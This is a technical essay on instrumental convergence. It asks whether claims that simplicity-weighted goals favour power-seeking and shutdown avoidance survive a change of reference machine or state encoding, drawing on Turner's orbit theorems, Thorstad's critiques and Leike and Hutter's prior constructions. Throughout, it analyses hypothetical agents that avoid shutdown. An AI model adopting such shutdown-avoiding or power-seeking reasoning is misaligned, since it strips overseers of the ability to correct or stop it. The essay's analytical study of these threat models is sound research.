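# Do claims that simple goals favour power-seeking depend on the reference machine and the description of states?

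## What is claimed when people say that simple goals favour seeking power?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gathering resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its best-known wording in 2012, and arguments that advanced artificial agents might resist shutdown rely heavily on it. For example, someone who wants to cure a disease and someone who wants to collect stamps both do better if they stay alive, and an artificial agent with almost any goal would seem to do better running than switched off.

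The claim that almost any goal favours staying on requires a way to weigh goals against one another, because there are infinitely many possible goals and some, such as the goal of shutting down, favour shutdown. Whether the claim is true may depend on the weights. The best-known theorem in this area counts goals equally within certain families. Many people find equal counting unrealistic and would rather weigh goals by simplicity, so that a goal with a short description counts for more than one with a long description. The claim then becomes that most of the weight falls on goals for which the agent does best by keeping its options open, and in particular by avoiding shutdown.

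### The environment and the goals

The mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines the environment without rewards, as a finite set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action. A separate reward function assigns a number to every state, and each reward function represents one goal that an agent in that environment could have.

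Most of what follows needs only a small environment, adapted from the Pac-Man example in Turner and Tadepalli (2022), *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, where the player either runs into a ghost or survives to eat a piece of fruit.

```
START -- shut down --> OFF     (stays there for ever)
START -- carry on  --> FORK
FORK  -- left      --> CHERRY  (stays there for ever)
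FORK  -- right     --> APPLE   (stays there for ever)
```

OFF, CHERRY and APPLE are terminal states, which the agent cannot leave. Shutting down leads only to OFF, while carrying on lets the agent reach either CHERRY or APPLE.

An action is optimal if it begins a course of action that earns at least as much reward over time as any other. A discount rate between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. At a rate of 0, the agent considers only the next state. At a rate of 1, it cares about its average reward in the long run. Since it will stay forever in one of the three terminal states, the rewards of START and FORK don't affect that average, and the agent heads for whichever terminal state has the highest reward.

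A reward function counts as power-seeking if the option-preserving action, here carrying on, is strictly better than shutting down. Reward functions that leave the agent indifferent, such as one that gives every state the same number, count neither for shutdown nor against it.

Here, a reward function describes whatever goal the agent ends up with, not the rewards engineers give it during training. Turner and Tadepalli mention Turner's argument that training an agent on a reward signal need not make that signal its goal.

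### Counting an orbit

Take the reward function that gives 10 to OFF, 5 to CHERRY and 0 to APPLE. A patient agent with this goal shuts down. Now shuffle the same three numbers among the same three states in every possible way. The resulting set is the orbit of the reward function, and Turner and Tadepalli list all six of its members for their version of the example:

| OFF | CHERRY | APPLE | Optimal first action |
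|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | shut down |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | shut down |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | carry on |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | carry on |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | carry on |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | carry on |

Four members of the orbit favour carrying on and two favour shutdown. This imbalance doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If a reward function gives OFF the strictly highest reward, swapping OFF's reward with CHERRY's gives CHERRY the highest reward, so carrying on becomes strictly optimal. Different starting functions give different results, because repeating the swap undoes it. So every orbit contains at least one power-seeking member for each member that favours shutdown. Swapping OFF's reward with APPLE's instead gives a second power-seeking member, which differs from any produced by the CHERRY swap because APPLE now has the highest reward.

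Turner and colleagues proved the general result in the 2021 version of their paper. They say an action tends to be optimal for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour it over the alternative as strictly favour the alternative. For agents that maximise average reward, most reward functions in this sense make it optimal to avoid any given terminal state, provided that the agent can reach at least one other. This applies to APPLE as well as OFF, since two thirds of the reward functions in the orbit above lead the agent somewhere other than APPLE. Shutdown differs in that it removes every other option at once, whereas an agent heading for APPLE passes through FORK, where it can still choose CHERRY.

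The 2021 theorem guarantees only that a set of goals related by swaps has at least as many power-seeking members as members of the opposite kind. Turner and Tadepalli later proved that n suitable swaps give at least n power-seeking members for each member of the opposite kind. With a thousand terminal states on the far side of FORK, counting each goal equally would favour carrying on by at least a thousand to one.

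The conditions are stricter for agents with a discount rate below 1. Turner and colleagues require that the futures open after one action contain a relabelled copy of the futures open after the other, with the same timing. The environment above doesn't meet this requirement, because the agent reaches OFF in one step and the fruit in two. An agent with a discount rate of 0 would compare only OFF with FORK, and across an orbit of distinct rewards, each has the higher reward exactly half the time. The lopsided count therefore depends on the agent being patient and the environment having the right structure.

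The same paper also defines a separate, numerical measure of power, written POWER. It is the average, over many goals, of how well an optimal agent can do from a given state, after a correction that leaves out the reward of the state itself and keeps the sum finite. If every state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1, then OFF has a POWER of 1/2, the mean of one draw, and FORK has 2/3, the mean of the larger of two draws. This ranking fits the intuition that FORK offers more control over the future. But the average depends on how probable each goal is, and Turner and colleagues note that POWER "is sensitive to choice of distribution". If all the probability is on the goal "1 for OFF and 0 elsewhere", OFF has the highest possible POWER and FORK has a POWER of 0.

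An action that leads to a state with more POWER can also be less likely to be optimal. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. When rewards are drawn uniformly at random, the first action is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. For arguments about shutdown, it is more useful to measure the share of the total weight of goals for which each action is strictly optimal.

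### Why count them equally?

Turner and colleagues state the main reservation in a footnote. Their use of "most" counts every member of an orbit equally, but they grant that some members may be more likely than others to be specified in practice. In their discussion, they argue that, without other information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking under their conditions. They acknowledge that there is other information, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that a goal without bad power-seeking incentives may still be hard to specify. They also stress that the theorems concern optimal agents in finite, fully observable environments and do not prove that a superintelligent system would seek power.

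The philosopher David Thorstad has pressed the reservation hardest. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he questions whether facts about permuted goals tell us anything about the goals an agent really has. Suppose a man assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street, -100 to robbing her, -150 to blackmail and -500 to murder. The four values can be assigned to the four acts in 24 ways, and in 18 of them a crime has the highest value. It does not follow that the man was lucky to turn out decent, or that a slightly different upbringing would probably have made him a criminal. Adding more crimes to the list would increase the share of assignments that favour a crime without making him any more dangerous.

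I think this is decisive against reading the orbit count directly as a probability. It is less telling against the broader worry, because Thorstad's examples rely on the assumption that moral learning works fairly well in both people and capable machines, and someone concerned about AI alignment will not grant that for machines. The argument does show that we need to supplement the count with an account of which goals are likely.

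Thorstad also objects to equal counting with an environment he calls Dreamland, which replaces the single OFF state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can move about in freely but never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorem's conclusion reverses, and most reward functions favour going to Dreamland. If one accepts this result, the danger has an easy remedy. Alternatively, one might reply that a sophisticated agent would see the Dreamland states as much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but points out that it abandons equal counting, because it gives more weight to reward functions that treat similar states similarly than to those that scatter rewards at random.

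People who do believe in instrumental convergence reached a similar view by a different argument. Nobody builds an agent by drawing its goal at random from all possible tables of numbers, and such tables are mostly noise. With a thousand terminal states and only the rewards 0 and 1, there are 2^1000 reward functions. Fewer than 2^990 programs are shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one reward function in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the list of its thousand values. Counting all reward functions equally therefore puts nearly all the weight on goals that no designer could state except by reading out the list. This motivates the proposal to apply Occam's razor and give more weight to goals with shorter descriptions.

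The orbit theorem does not settle whether a simplicity-based distribution over reward functions favours carrying on or shutdown. The theorem covers probability distributions as well as single reward functions, so a simplicity-based distribution has an orbit too. But the other members of that orbit are versions of the distribution in which the "simple" goals are the ones that look simple after the states are shuffled. At least as many members of the orbit favour carrying on as favour shutdown, and the original distribution could be on either side.

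### Weighing goals by length

Algorithmic information theory measures simplicity by the length of computer programs. The programs run on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can imitate any other computer when given a suitable program, much as a laptop can run an emulator of an old games console. The universal machine used to measure program length is called the reference machine, written U. Choosing U is in effect choosing a programming language.

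The programs have to be self-delimiting, which means that the machine can tell where a program ends without an end-of-file symbol, as *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) explains. If the only valid programs were 0, 10 and 11, the machine could read the stream 10011 only as 10, then 0, then 11. This requirement keeps the total weight finite when each program of length l has weight 2^-l. The three programs above have weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which sum to 1, and Kraft's inequality guarantees that the weights of any set of self-delimiting programs sum to at most 1.

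The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, K, is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has a short program, whereas a typical random string has none much shorter than itself. For a reward function, the program takes a state as input and returns that state's reward. A function that returns 1 for OFF and 0 for every other state takes about a line of code, while one that assigns patternless rewards to a thousand states needs a table.

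A simplicity prior gives each reward function a weight proportional to 2^-K, where K is the length in bits of its shortest description. Every extra bit halves the weight, so a goal with a 20-bit description weighs 1,024 times as much as one with a 30-bit description. *Quantum Kolmogorov Complexity Based on Classical Descriptions* calls this weighting "a rigorous form of Occam's Razor". The prior covers only computable reward functions, which excludes nothing that a designer could write down.

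The simplicity-weighted odds are the total weight of all power-seeking reward functions divided by the total weight of all those for which the other action is strictly optimal. If the power-seeking total is 0.03 and the shutdown total is 0.01, the odds are 3. Reward functions that leave the agent indifferent count towards neither total, and any constant used to make the weights sum to 1 cancels out.

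The claim that simple goals favour power-seeking then means that these odds exceed 1, and usually that they far exceed it. A weaker claim, which has its own theorem, is that power-seeking goals hold at least some non-negligible share of the weight; odds of 1 to 1,000 might satisfy it. Nobody can settle either claim by calculating the odds. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* notes that description length can be approximated only from above. A search can find shorter and shorter programs for a goal, but no general method can certify that the shortest one found is the shortest there is. The arguments on both sides must therefore rely on bounds and comparisons.

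The odds concern how common the preference for staying on is among the goals an agent might have. This is one premise in a longer argument, so even odds far above 1 would leave much unsettled. An agent can prefer CHERRY to OFF without harming anyone. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity.

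### Two free choices

K depends on two choices. One is the reference machine. According to *Algorithmic information theory* (2008), the definition of K for a single machine "is still highly sensitive" to the choice of machine. The usual remedy is to pick a universal machine and measure K on it. But there are infinitely many universal machines, and a goal that takes one instruction on one of them may take pages of code on another.

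The other decision is how to represent states as input. A program receives a string of symbols or a list of numbers that stands for the state of the world. The rule that assigns strings to states is the state encoding, written e. One encoding might number the states of the little environment from 0 to 4, and another might supply a picture of the screen. "1 for OFF" is a very short program if OFF has the number 0, and a longer one if the program must first work out from the pixels that the game is over.

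With both choices in view, the description length of a reward function R is

```
K_{U,e}(R) = length of the shortest program p such that, for every state s,
             U returns R(s) when it receives p and e(s)
```

and the odds inherit both subscripts:

```
Odds_{U,e} = (sum of 2^-K_{U,e}(R) over all power-seeking R)
             / (sum of 2^-K_{U,e}(R) over all R that strictly favour shutdown)
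```

Suppose there are a thousand terminal states, including OFF, and each possible goal gives a reward of 1 in one particular state and 0 everywhere else. Counting the goals equally gives odds of 999 to 1 in favour of staying on. If a program for each goal takes 30 bits, about ten of which specify the state, then all the goals have equal weight and the simplicity-weighted odds are also 999 to 1. Now suppose that the programming language has a short word for OFF, so that the goal of being off takes only 20 bits while the others still take 30. The odds become 999 × 2^-30 divided by 2^-20, which is 999/1,024, or about 0.98 to 1.

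A ten-bit difference in program length is enough to cancel a thousand-to-one advantage, and it could come from either the reference machine or the encoding of states. The machine might have a built-in instruction that tests for shutdown, or the encoding might begin every state's string with a bit that is 1 when the agent is off, so the program only has to copy that bit. Neither change affects the environment, the agent's options or the set of possible goals.

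The example is contrived, and real languages may contain nothing like it. Defenders of simplicity arguments can also appeal to a classical theorem that changing the universal machine alters description lengths by at most a constant. But people who argue that simple goals favour power-seeking seldom say which machine U and which encoding e they mean, so their conclusion has to hold for every reasonable choice of U and e. The question is whether a reasonable change of machine or encoding can turn odds above 1 into odds below 1.

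## How much does the invariance theorem guarantee?

An emulator for an old games console has the same size whichever game it runs, and the invariance theorem applies this observation to program lengths. If U and V are universal machines and the state encoding stays fixed, there is a number c such that

```
K_U(R) ≤ K_V(R) + c      for every reward function R
```

The theorem holds because U, being universal, has a self-delimiting program i that imitates V. If p is the shortest program that computes R on V, then putting i directly in front of p gives a program that computes R on U. U reads i, detects where it ends, and then processes p and the encoded state exactly as V would. The combined program's length is the length of i plus the length of p, and the shortest program for R on U can't be longer than that. So c can be the length of the interpreter i, which doesn't depend on R. Swapping U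 and V gives a constant for the opposite direction, which may be a different size.

According to the encyclopedia article *Kolmogorov complexity*, Ray Solomonoff published the theorem in 1960 and more fully in 1964, Andrey Kolmogorov found it independently in 1965, and Gregory Chaitin submitted his own paper on it in 1966. *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (Kolmogorov 1968), an English reprint of the 1965 paper, gives a slightly broader version than the one above. In that version, a well-chosen method of description is never worse than any other computable method, universal or not, by more than a constant.

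The invariance theorem's bound also holds for a change of state encoding if a program can translate one encoding into the other, because the translator can take the interpreter's place at the start of the program that specifies the goal.

### From lengths to odds

The theorem is about description lengths, but the claim about power-seeking is about a ratio of weights, so we need to convert lengths into weights. Let c1 be the most bits that any description gains when we move from U to V, and c2 the most that any gains when we move from V to U. Each extra bit halves a goal's weight, so moving from U to V can divide a weight by at most 2^c1 and multiply it by at most 2^c2.

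Whether a reward function is power-seeking depends on the environment and not on the machine, so both machines sort the goals into the same two groups. The worst case for someone who claims that simple goals favour power-seeking is that every power-seeking goal becomes c1 bits longer while every shutdown goal becomes c2 bits shorter. The numerator of the odds then shrinks by 2^c1 and the denominator grows by 2^c2. The reverse can happen too, which gives

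```
Odds_U × 2^-(c1+c2)  ≤  Odds_V  ≤  Odds_U × 2^(c1+c2)
```

Suppose both constants are 20 bits, which is less than three characters of ordinary text. The odds on U and V can then differ by a factor of up to 2^40, or about 1.1 × 10^12. If the odds on U are 1,000 to 1 in favour of staying on, the theorem allows odds on V anywhere from about 10^15 to 1 in favour of staying on to about a billion to 1 in favour of shutdown.

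The theorem guarantees the same verdict on another machine only if the odds, expressed in bits (their base-2 logarithm), are greater than c1 + c2. Odds of 1,000 to 1 are about 10 bits, so the two constants would have to total less than that.

A verdict that fails the test may still hold on V. The bound assumes that the weights of the two groups of goals move in opposite directions, but they will often move together. If V is the same as U except that every program must begin with the same 100 meaningless bits, every description grows by 100 bits, every weight shrinks by the same factor, and the odds don't change. The tightest constants are then c1 = 100 and c2 = -100, which add up to zero. But the constants in the proof are interpreter lengths, which can't be negative, so the resulting bound will usually overstate the possible change.

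Kraft's inequality further limits the claim, because it keeps the total weight of all goals at or below 1. If the simplest goal that favours shutdown takes k bits to describe on U, that goal alone gives the shutdown side a weight of at least 2^-k. The power-seeking side weighs less than 1, so the odds in its favour are less than 2^k, or k bits. The claim can therefore pass the test only if k is greater than c1 + c2. In the small environment, the goal of being off takes about a line of code, so the two constants would have to total less than that.

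A defender could reply that in the real world it is much harder to specify that a particular machine is off. It might take thousands of bits, which would allow far larger odds. That may be right, but it depends on what the encoding records and requires that no other short goal favours shutdown.

### How long are real interpreters?

The shortest interpreters come from languages designed to be small. The computer scientist John Tromp invented binary lambda calculus in 2004 to give description length a concrete definition. Its programs are strings of bits in which 00 begins a function, 01 applies one expression to another, and a run of 1s followed by a 0 stands for a variable. Tromp explains in *Binary Lambda Calculus* that the constant for any other description method is the length of an interpreter for that method in his language. His interpreter for the language itself takes 232 bits (29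 bytes). The programmer Justine (2022) gives a smaller figure of 170 bits (21.25 bytes).

A self-interpreter's length is not strictly a translation constant, because translating a language into itself takes no extra code. A designer could also make the self-interpreter very short by adding a single instruction that means "interpret what follows". The figure is still a useful guide to scale, because an interpreter for a different language of the same size must also read the code, keep track of variables and carry out the steps.

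Some published interpreters connect two different languages. Tromp has one for Brainfuck, a deliberately awkward language with eight one-character commands. Justine's binary lambda calculus interpreter takes 383 bytes of machine code for a standard PC processor, and Justine (2021) reports a 436-byte Lisp interpreter that fits in the boot sector of a floppy disk. *LambdaLisp*, a fairly complete Lisp that runs on lambda calculus, is much larger. It supports strings, classes and 32-bit integers, and its code takes up 42 pages, or roughly 164,000 bits.

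| Interpreter for | Runs on | Length in bits | Factor 2^length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary lambda calculus | itself | 232 | about 10^70 | Tromp |
| Brainfuck | byte version of binary lambda calculus | 829 | over 10^249 | Tromp |
| Binary lambda calculus | PC processor | 3,064 | about 10^922 | Justine |
| Lisp | PC processor | 3,488 | about 10^1,050 | Justine |
| Lisp with many extras | binary lambda calculus | about 164,000 | about 10^49,000 | *LambdaLisp* |

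Each row gives a constant for one direction only, and the test needs both. Tromp leaves the translation from his language to Brainfuck as an exercise for "die-hard Brainfuck programmers". Even if that translation took zero bits, the 829 bits in the other direction would allow the odds to change by a factor of more than 10^249. If translation took 232 bits each way, the odds would have to exceed about 5 × 10^139 to pass the test. For comparison, a thousand terminal states gave odds of 999 to 1 when every goal counted equally.

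The two Lisps differ in length by a factor of nearly 50, partly because one offers much more than the other. Richer languages need longer interpreters, but they also make it easier to write interpreters for other languages. Justine says that the 436-byte system is powerful enough for a user to write a Lisp interpreter in 40 lines of Lisp. So the constant may be small in one direction and very large in the other, and the sum of the two limits the odds.

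These constants are also large compared with the lengths of the descriptions at issue. Tromp's program that prints the primes, as a 1 for each prime and a 0 for every other number, is 167 bits long, which is shorter than the shortest interpreter in the table. A reward function that rewards only one state in a small environment should be simpler than the primes.

In practice, a programmer moving a three-line function from Python to JavaScript rewrites it rather than adding a Python interpreter, and the new version is about as long as the old one. Differences in program length between ordinary languages are therefore much smaller than the length of an interpreter, but they can still matter. Suppose an environment has ten states numbered 0 to 9, OFF is state 0, and a program is an expression in the state's number s, at eight bits a character. The goal of being in state 5 is `s==5` in both languages,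 which takes 32 bits. For the goal of being off, the obvious short program in Python is `s<1`, which takes 24 bits. JavaScript accepts that too, but it also has `!s`, which is true only when s is 0 and takes 16 bits.

Moving from Python to JavaScript thus leaves the weight of the state-5 goal unchanged and multiplies the weight of the OFF goal by 2^8, or 256. The difference comes from the exclamation mark, which nobody chose with shutdown in mind. If the other weights stayed the same, odds of 1,000 to 1 would still favour the same side, while odds of 100 to 1 might reverse. An everyday change of language might therefore have only a modest effect, but the invariance theorem cannot establish this. That would require a separate argument about which languages are reasonable and how much they differ on short programs.

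### Why the constant is harmless for long strings and for prediction

Kolmogorov wrote that he designed the theorem for amounts of information so large that the constant is negligible. He thought it meaningless to ask how much information 0110 conveys about 1100. But he expected "reasonable" choices of method to give estimates that differ by "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands", and he concluded that the text of *War and Peace* has, for practical purposes, a single complexity.

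For a long text such as a novel, the choice of reference machine makes little difference. If the text has a description of a million bits, an uncertainty of 232 bits is about 0.02 per cent, which is too small to affect a typical use of description length, such as judging how compressible the text is.

A simplicity prior is more sensitive to the constant, because the ratio of two goals' weights depends on the absolute difference between their description lengths. If one goal has a description of 1,000,000 bits and another has one of 1,000,020 bits, the first weighs about a million times as much, although the lengths differ by only 0.002 per cent. The constant therefore matters even when descriptions are long. The prior also gives its greatest weights to goals with very short descriptions, which are closer in length to 0110 than to *War and Peace*. Even Kolmogorov's optimistic figure of hundreds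 of bits for the constant would mean a factor of at least 2^100, or about 10^30, in the weights.

The theorem does give real protection in sequence prediction, the problem for which Solomonoff developed these ideas. An idealised predictor sees a sequence of bits one at a time and guesses the next. It gives every program a weight of 2^-length and discards any program whose output disagrees with the bits so far. It then adds up the weights of the remaining programs that print 0 next and of those that print 1, and guesses the bit with the larger total.

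Suppose a program of K bits prints the sequence. Each time the predictor guesses wrong, at least half of the remaining weight was on wrong programs, which the predictor then discards. The total weight starts at 1 or less, so at most 2^-n remains after n mistakes. The predictor never discards the correct program, which has weight 2^-K, so 2^-K ≤ 2^-n and therefore n ≤ K. The predictor makes at most K mistakes, however long the sequence is.

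Changing the machine now does very little harm. If K is 1,000 on U and the program grows by 232 bits on V, the guarantee weakens from at most 1,000 mistakes to at most 1,232. Over a sequence of a billion bits, that is still fewer than one mistake in 800,000. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) makes the general point that changing the machine changes the number of errors only by a constant, and that in this sense prediction works on any universal machine.

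The proof needs a stream of data that keeps contradicting wrong programs. The argument that simple goals favour power-seeking has no such stream, because it applies the prior before anyone has seen what the agent does. Evidence could in principle make up for a bad choice of machine. An observation that is twice as probable if the agent has a power-seeking goal doubles the odds that it has one, so forty independent observations of that kind would offset the 40 bits in the worked example. Observing whether the agent shuts down when it could carry on would settle the matter, but that is what the argument is supposed to predict.

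Training supplies the missing data only for questions it bears on, even though developers see a great deal of an agent's behaviour before they deploy it. Suppose shutdown never comes up in training, and two candidate goals lead to the same actions in every situation that does come up. If the agent later faces shutdown, one goal would have it stay on and the other would have it shut down. Both goals fit everything the developers have seen, so the ratio between their weights stays where the prior put it, and more training of the same kind won't change it. Training that includes shutdown can rule out one of the two.

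Leike and Hutter describe a close parallel in AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI holds a simplicity prior over all computable environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but in general not of those it never tries. If its prior makes a harmless action look disastrous, AIXI may avoid that action for ever and so never correct the mistake. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can have no invariance theorem, and they support this with examples of reference machines on which it behaves very badly.

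AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction when it cares only about its next reward, because it gets feedback whatever it guesses. With a longer horizon, it can cut itself off from the evidence that would correct it. Leike and Hutter note that adding an exploration component alleviates the problem by supplying some of that evidence. But someone weighing the possible goals of an agent that doesn't exist yet can't gather evidence by exploring.

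## Can a different machine reverse the answer?

The invariance theorem allows a change of machine to shift the odds by an enormous factor, but it doesn't show that any machine produces such a shift. Some do, because any universal machine can be modified to put almost all the weight on any chosen goal while remaining universal.

### Building the machine

Pick any computable reward function and call it R0. It might be the goal of being off. Then pick a whole number k and build a machine V that works like this:

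```
Read the program one bit at a time.
If a 0 turns up among the first k bits, stop reading and return R0(s).
If the first k bits are all 1, run U on the rest of the program.
```

V receives states in the same encoding as U. With k = 3, the programs 0, 10 and 110 all compute R0, while 111 followed by p does whatever p does on U. V can detect where each program ends, because the first three end at their 0 and the others end where U would stop reading p.

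V is universal because U is. To make V imitate some third machine, write k ones and then the interpreter that makes U imitate it. Descriptions don't get much longer either. If p is the shortest program for a reward function on U, then k ones followed by p computes the same function on V, so

```
K_V(R) ≤ K_U(R) + k      for every reward function R
```

Every goal except R0 becomes exactly k bits longer. R0 now has a one-bit program, 0.

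The effect on the weights is easiest to see when a goal's weight is the sum of 2^-length over all the programs that compute it, as in Solomonoff's predictor. We can write a random program for V by flipping a coin, with heads for 1 and tails for 0. V runs U only if the first k flips all come up heads, which has probability 2^-k. Otherwise it computes R0. So R0 holds at least 1 - 2^-k of the weight, and all other goals together hold at most 2^-k.

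With k = 10, R0 has at least 1,023/1,024 of the weight. If R0 is a power-seeking reward, such as 1 for CHERRY and 0 elsewhere, power-seeking rewards therefore have over 99.9 per cent of the weight, whatever odds U gave. If R0 is the goal of being off, they have under 0.1 per cent, again whatever odds U gave.

The simplicity prior counts only the shortest program for each goal, which changes R0's weight to 1/2. All the other goals together still have a weight of at most 2^-k, so the odds in favour of R0's side are at least 2^(k-1).

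| k (most bits any description gains) | Least share of R0, all programs counted | Least odds for R0's side, shortest programs only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 2 | 75% | 2 to 1 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 512 to 1 |
| 20 | 99.9999% | about 524,000 to 1 |

Even k = 1 is enough to reverse the answer. The power-seeking goals have a total weight of less than 1 on U, and so less than 1/2 on V, where the program 0 alone gives the goal of being off a weight of 1/2.

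Switching from U to V can overturn odds of a million to one, even though the translation adds at most one bit to a goal's length and so at most halves its weight. Translating back from V to U can add more, because R0 grows from one bit to its full length on U. The two translation constants add up to K_U(R0) bits, and if R0 is the simplest goal that favours shutdown, Kraft's inequality keeps the odds on U below 2^K_U(R0) to one. So no claim that simple goals favour power-seeking can hold on every universal machine, however large the odds it starts with.

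The weaker claim, that power-seeking goals hold at least some non-negligible share of the weight, has the same problem. Their share on V is never zero, because V runs any program for U that is preceded by k ones. But a large enough k pushes the share below any positive threshold.

### A known trick, applied to goals

When all programs are counted, V's prior is a mixture that gives weight 2^-k to U's prior and weight 1 - 2^-k to certainty about R0. Such mixtures are standard in algorithmic information theory. Leike and Hutter use a short lemma that a mixture is still a universal prior if it gives any positive weight to a universal prior and the rest to any other computable candidate.

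*(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) proves that, for priors over strings of bits, every blend that gives some weight to each candidate, with weights that a program can approximate from below, is exactly the prior of some universal machine. The proof assigns code words whose lengths produce the required weights. To give a candidate a weight of 3/8, for example, the machine's builder reserves one two-bit code word and one three-bit code word for it, since 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. Requiring that a prior come from a universal machine therefore barely restricts the weights.

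Other work uses this trick on related problems. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that for a short sequence and any finite continuation, one can choose a machine that predicts that continuation, although the effect fades as the sequence grows. The closest precedent for goals is *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), which is about inferring what people want from what they do. It splits a person's behaviour into a reward function and a planner, the rule that turns rewards into actions, and argues that simplicity won't pick out the right split. The paper acknowledges that the argument fails in a degenerate language that encodes one chosen pair as the string 0 and gives every other pair an extremely long encoding. Its formal propositions therefore cover only "reasonable" languages, and it describes defining which languages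 are reasonable as a long-standing open problem.

### How a choice of machine can make any agent look clever or stupid

Researchers have studied the effect of the machine most thoroughly for a measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned it into a formula by averaging the agent's performance over all computable environments, with more weight on the simple ones:

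```
intelligence of agent π = sum over environments μ of 2^-K(μ) × (total reward π expects in μ)
```

Each environment in this formula includes the rewards it gives, which total at most 1. The measure depends on the reference machine because K does.

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, picked an arbitrary environment and built a machine on which the one-bit program 1 computes it, while programs for every other environment begin with a long run of zeros. An agent's score on this machine is half its expected reward in the chosen environment, plus a remainder that can be made arbitrarily small. If the chosen environment is a particular card game, the measure of general intelligence is in effect a measure of skill at that game. Hibbard's machine is nearly the same as V, with zeros in place of ones and environments in place of goals.

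Leike and Hutter worked out the consequences in most detail, using AIXI, the agent that plans with a simplicity prior over environments. Their first construction, the indifference prior, applies to an AIXI that cares only about its first m steps. Suppose it has two actions, 0 and 1. The new reference machine uses the first m bits of each program to scramble the agent's actions before passing them to the old machine. A 1 flips the action at that step, and a 0 leaves it unchanged. Every scrambling pattern has equal weight, so on average the environment responds in the same way whatever the agent does. Every course of action is therefore optimal.

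Their second construction, the dogmatic prior, makes AIXI follow any computable policy π chosen in advance. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let ξ be the forecast of an ordinary universal prior, averaged over all environments. An environment ν matches ξ while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. The new prior puts a weight of 1/2 on ν and ε/2 on ξ, where ε is a small positive number.

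The proof that AIXI follows π has two steps. First, ν and ξ predict the same observations as long as the agent follows π, so the probability of ν stays at 1/(1+ε). Second, if the agent deviates, it gets no reward under ν and at most 1 under ξ, which has probability ε/(1+ε), so its expected reward is less than ε. If it follows π, its expected reward is the one the ordinary prior gives for π. Whenever that exceeds ε, following π is the only optimal action. With ε = 0.01, AIXI follows π unless the expected reward from π falls to about one per cent of the maximum.

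Leike and Hutter describe a policy for predicting bits that gets only every third bit right. It earns an average reward of 1/3, less than the 1/2 that random guessing would earn, but AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior keeps following it.

These constructions let them move intelligence scores up or down at will:

- An AIXI built with a suitable dogmatic prior can score as close as one likes to the lowest possible score on some other machine.
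- An ordinary AIXI can score almost zero if the machine behind the measure changes instead. The new machine puts nearly all the weight on an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to no reward for ever and any other first action leads to full reward for ever. The proof uses nothing about AIXI except its first action, so it would sink any other policy in the same way.
- Any computable policy can score almost the maximum on some machine, including the policy of doing nothing.

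They also prove that no policy does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some, because for any two policies, some environments reward the first and punish the second, and others do the reverse. Any ranking of agents across all environments must therefore come from the weights given to the environments.

In these results, the prior is over environments, since AIXI has a fixed goal of maximising reward but is uncertain which environment it is in. The argument about power-seeking instead takes the environment as given and puts the prior over goals. Changing the odds therefore doesn't require a trap like ν, because the reference machine can put the weight directly on the desired goal.

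Another difference is that AIXI acts on its prior, so a bad machine makes it behave badly. If a forecaster uses a simplicity prior to guess an agent's goals, a bad machine makes the forecast wrong but doesn't change the agent. The choice of machine would affect the agent only if whatever gives it its goals, such as a training process, favours goals that are short in some particular language.

### Are these machines too contrived to matter?

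An obvious objection is that nobody would use a machine like V, which has the answer built into it. Leike and Hutter themselves say that the machines behind their two priors should count as unnatural. In 2007, before these results appeared, Legg and Hutter granted that changing the machine can alter the relative intelligence of agents. But they expected that replacing one simple machine with another would have little effect on highly intelligent agents, and said that natural choices of machine didn't much affect the ranking of the simple agents they discussed.

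Those agents included one that acts at random, one that remembers which action earned the most reward after each observation, and one that also remembers the previous step. The third can exploit every regularity the second can, and some that it can't, so it will usually score higher under any ordinary weighting. To reverse the ranking, a machine would have to favour environments in which learning does harm. Legg and Hutter describe one in which a questioner gives the player ten dollars for each yes, but shoots anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. A player that hadn't learned that saying yes earns money might survive.

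Power-seeking and shutdown goals don't obviously have this relation to each other. They form separate groups, each with its own total weight, and a machine can shorten the description of a goal in one group without lengthening any in the other. A parallel argument for goals would have to match each simple shutdown goal with power-seeking goals that are about as simple.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tested the claim about natural machines. Their reference machine was a version of Brainfuck with an added command that writes a random symbol. They generated random programs, treated each as an environment, and averaged the rewards that several agents earned. Over episodes of 100,000 steps, the agents' scores rose in the expected order, from one that acts at random, through several standard learning methods, to an approximation of AIXI. The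 approximation ranked lower in shorter episodes, but the others kept their order. Changing the number of symbols, the layout of the output or the limit on computing time gave similar results.

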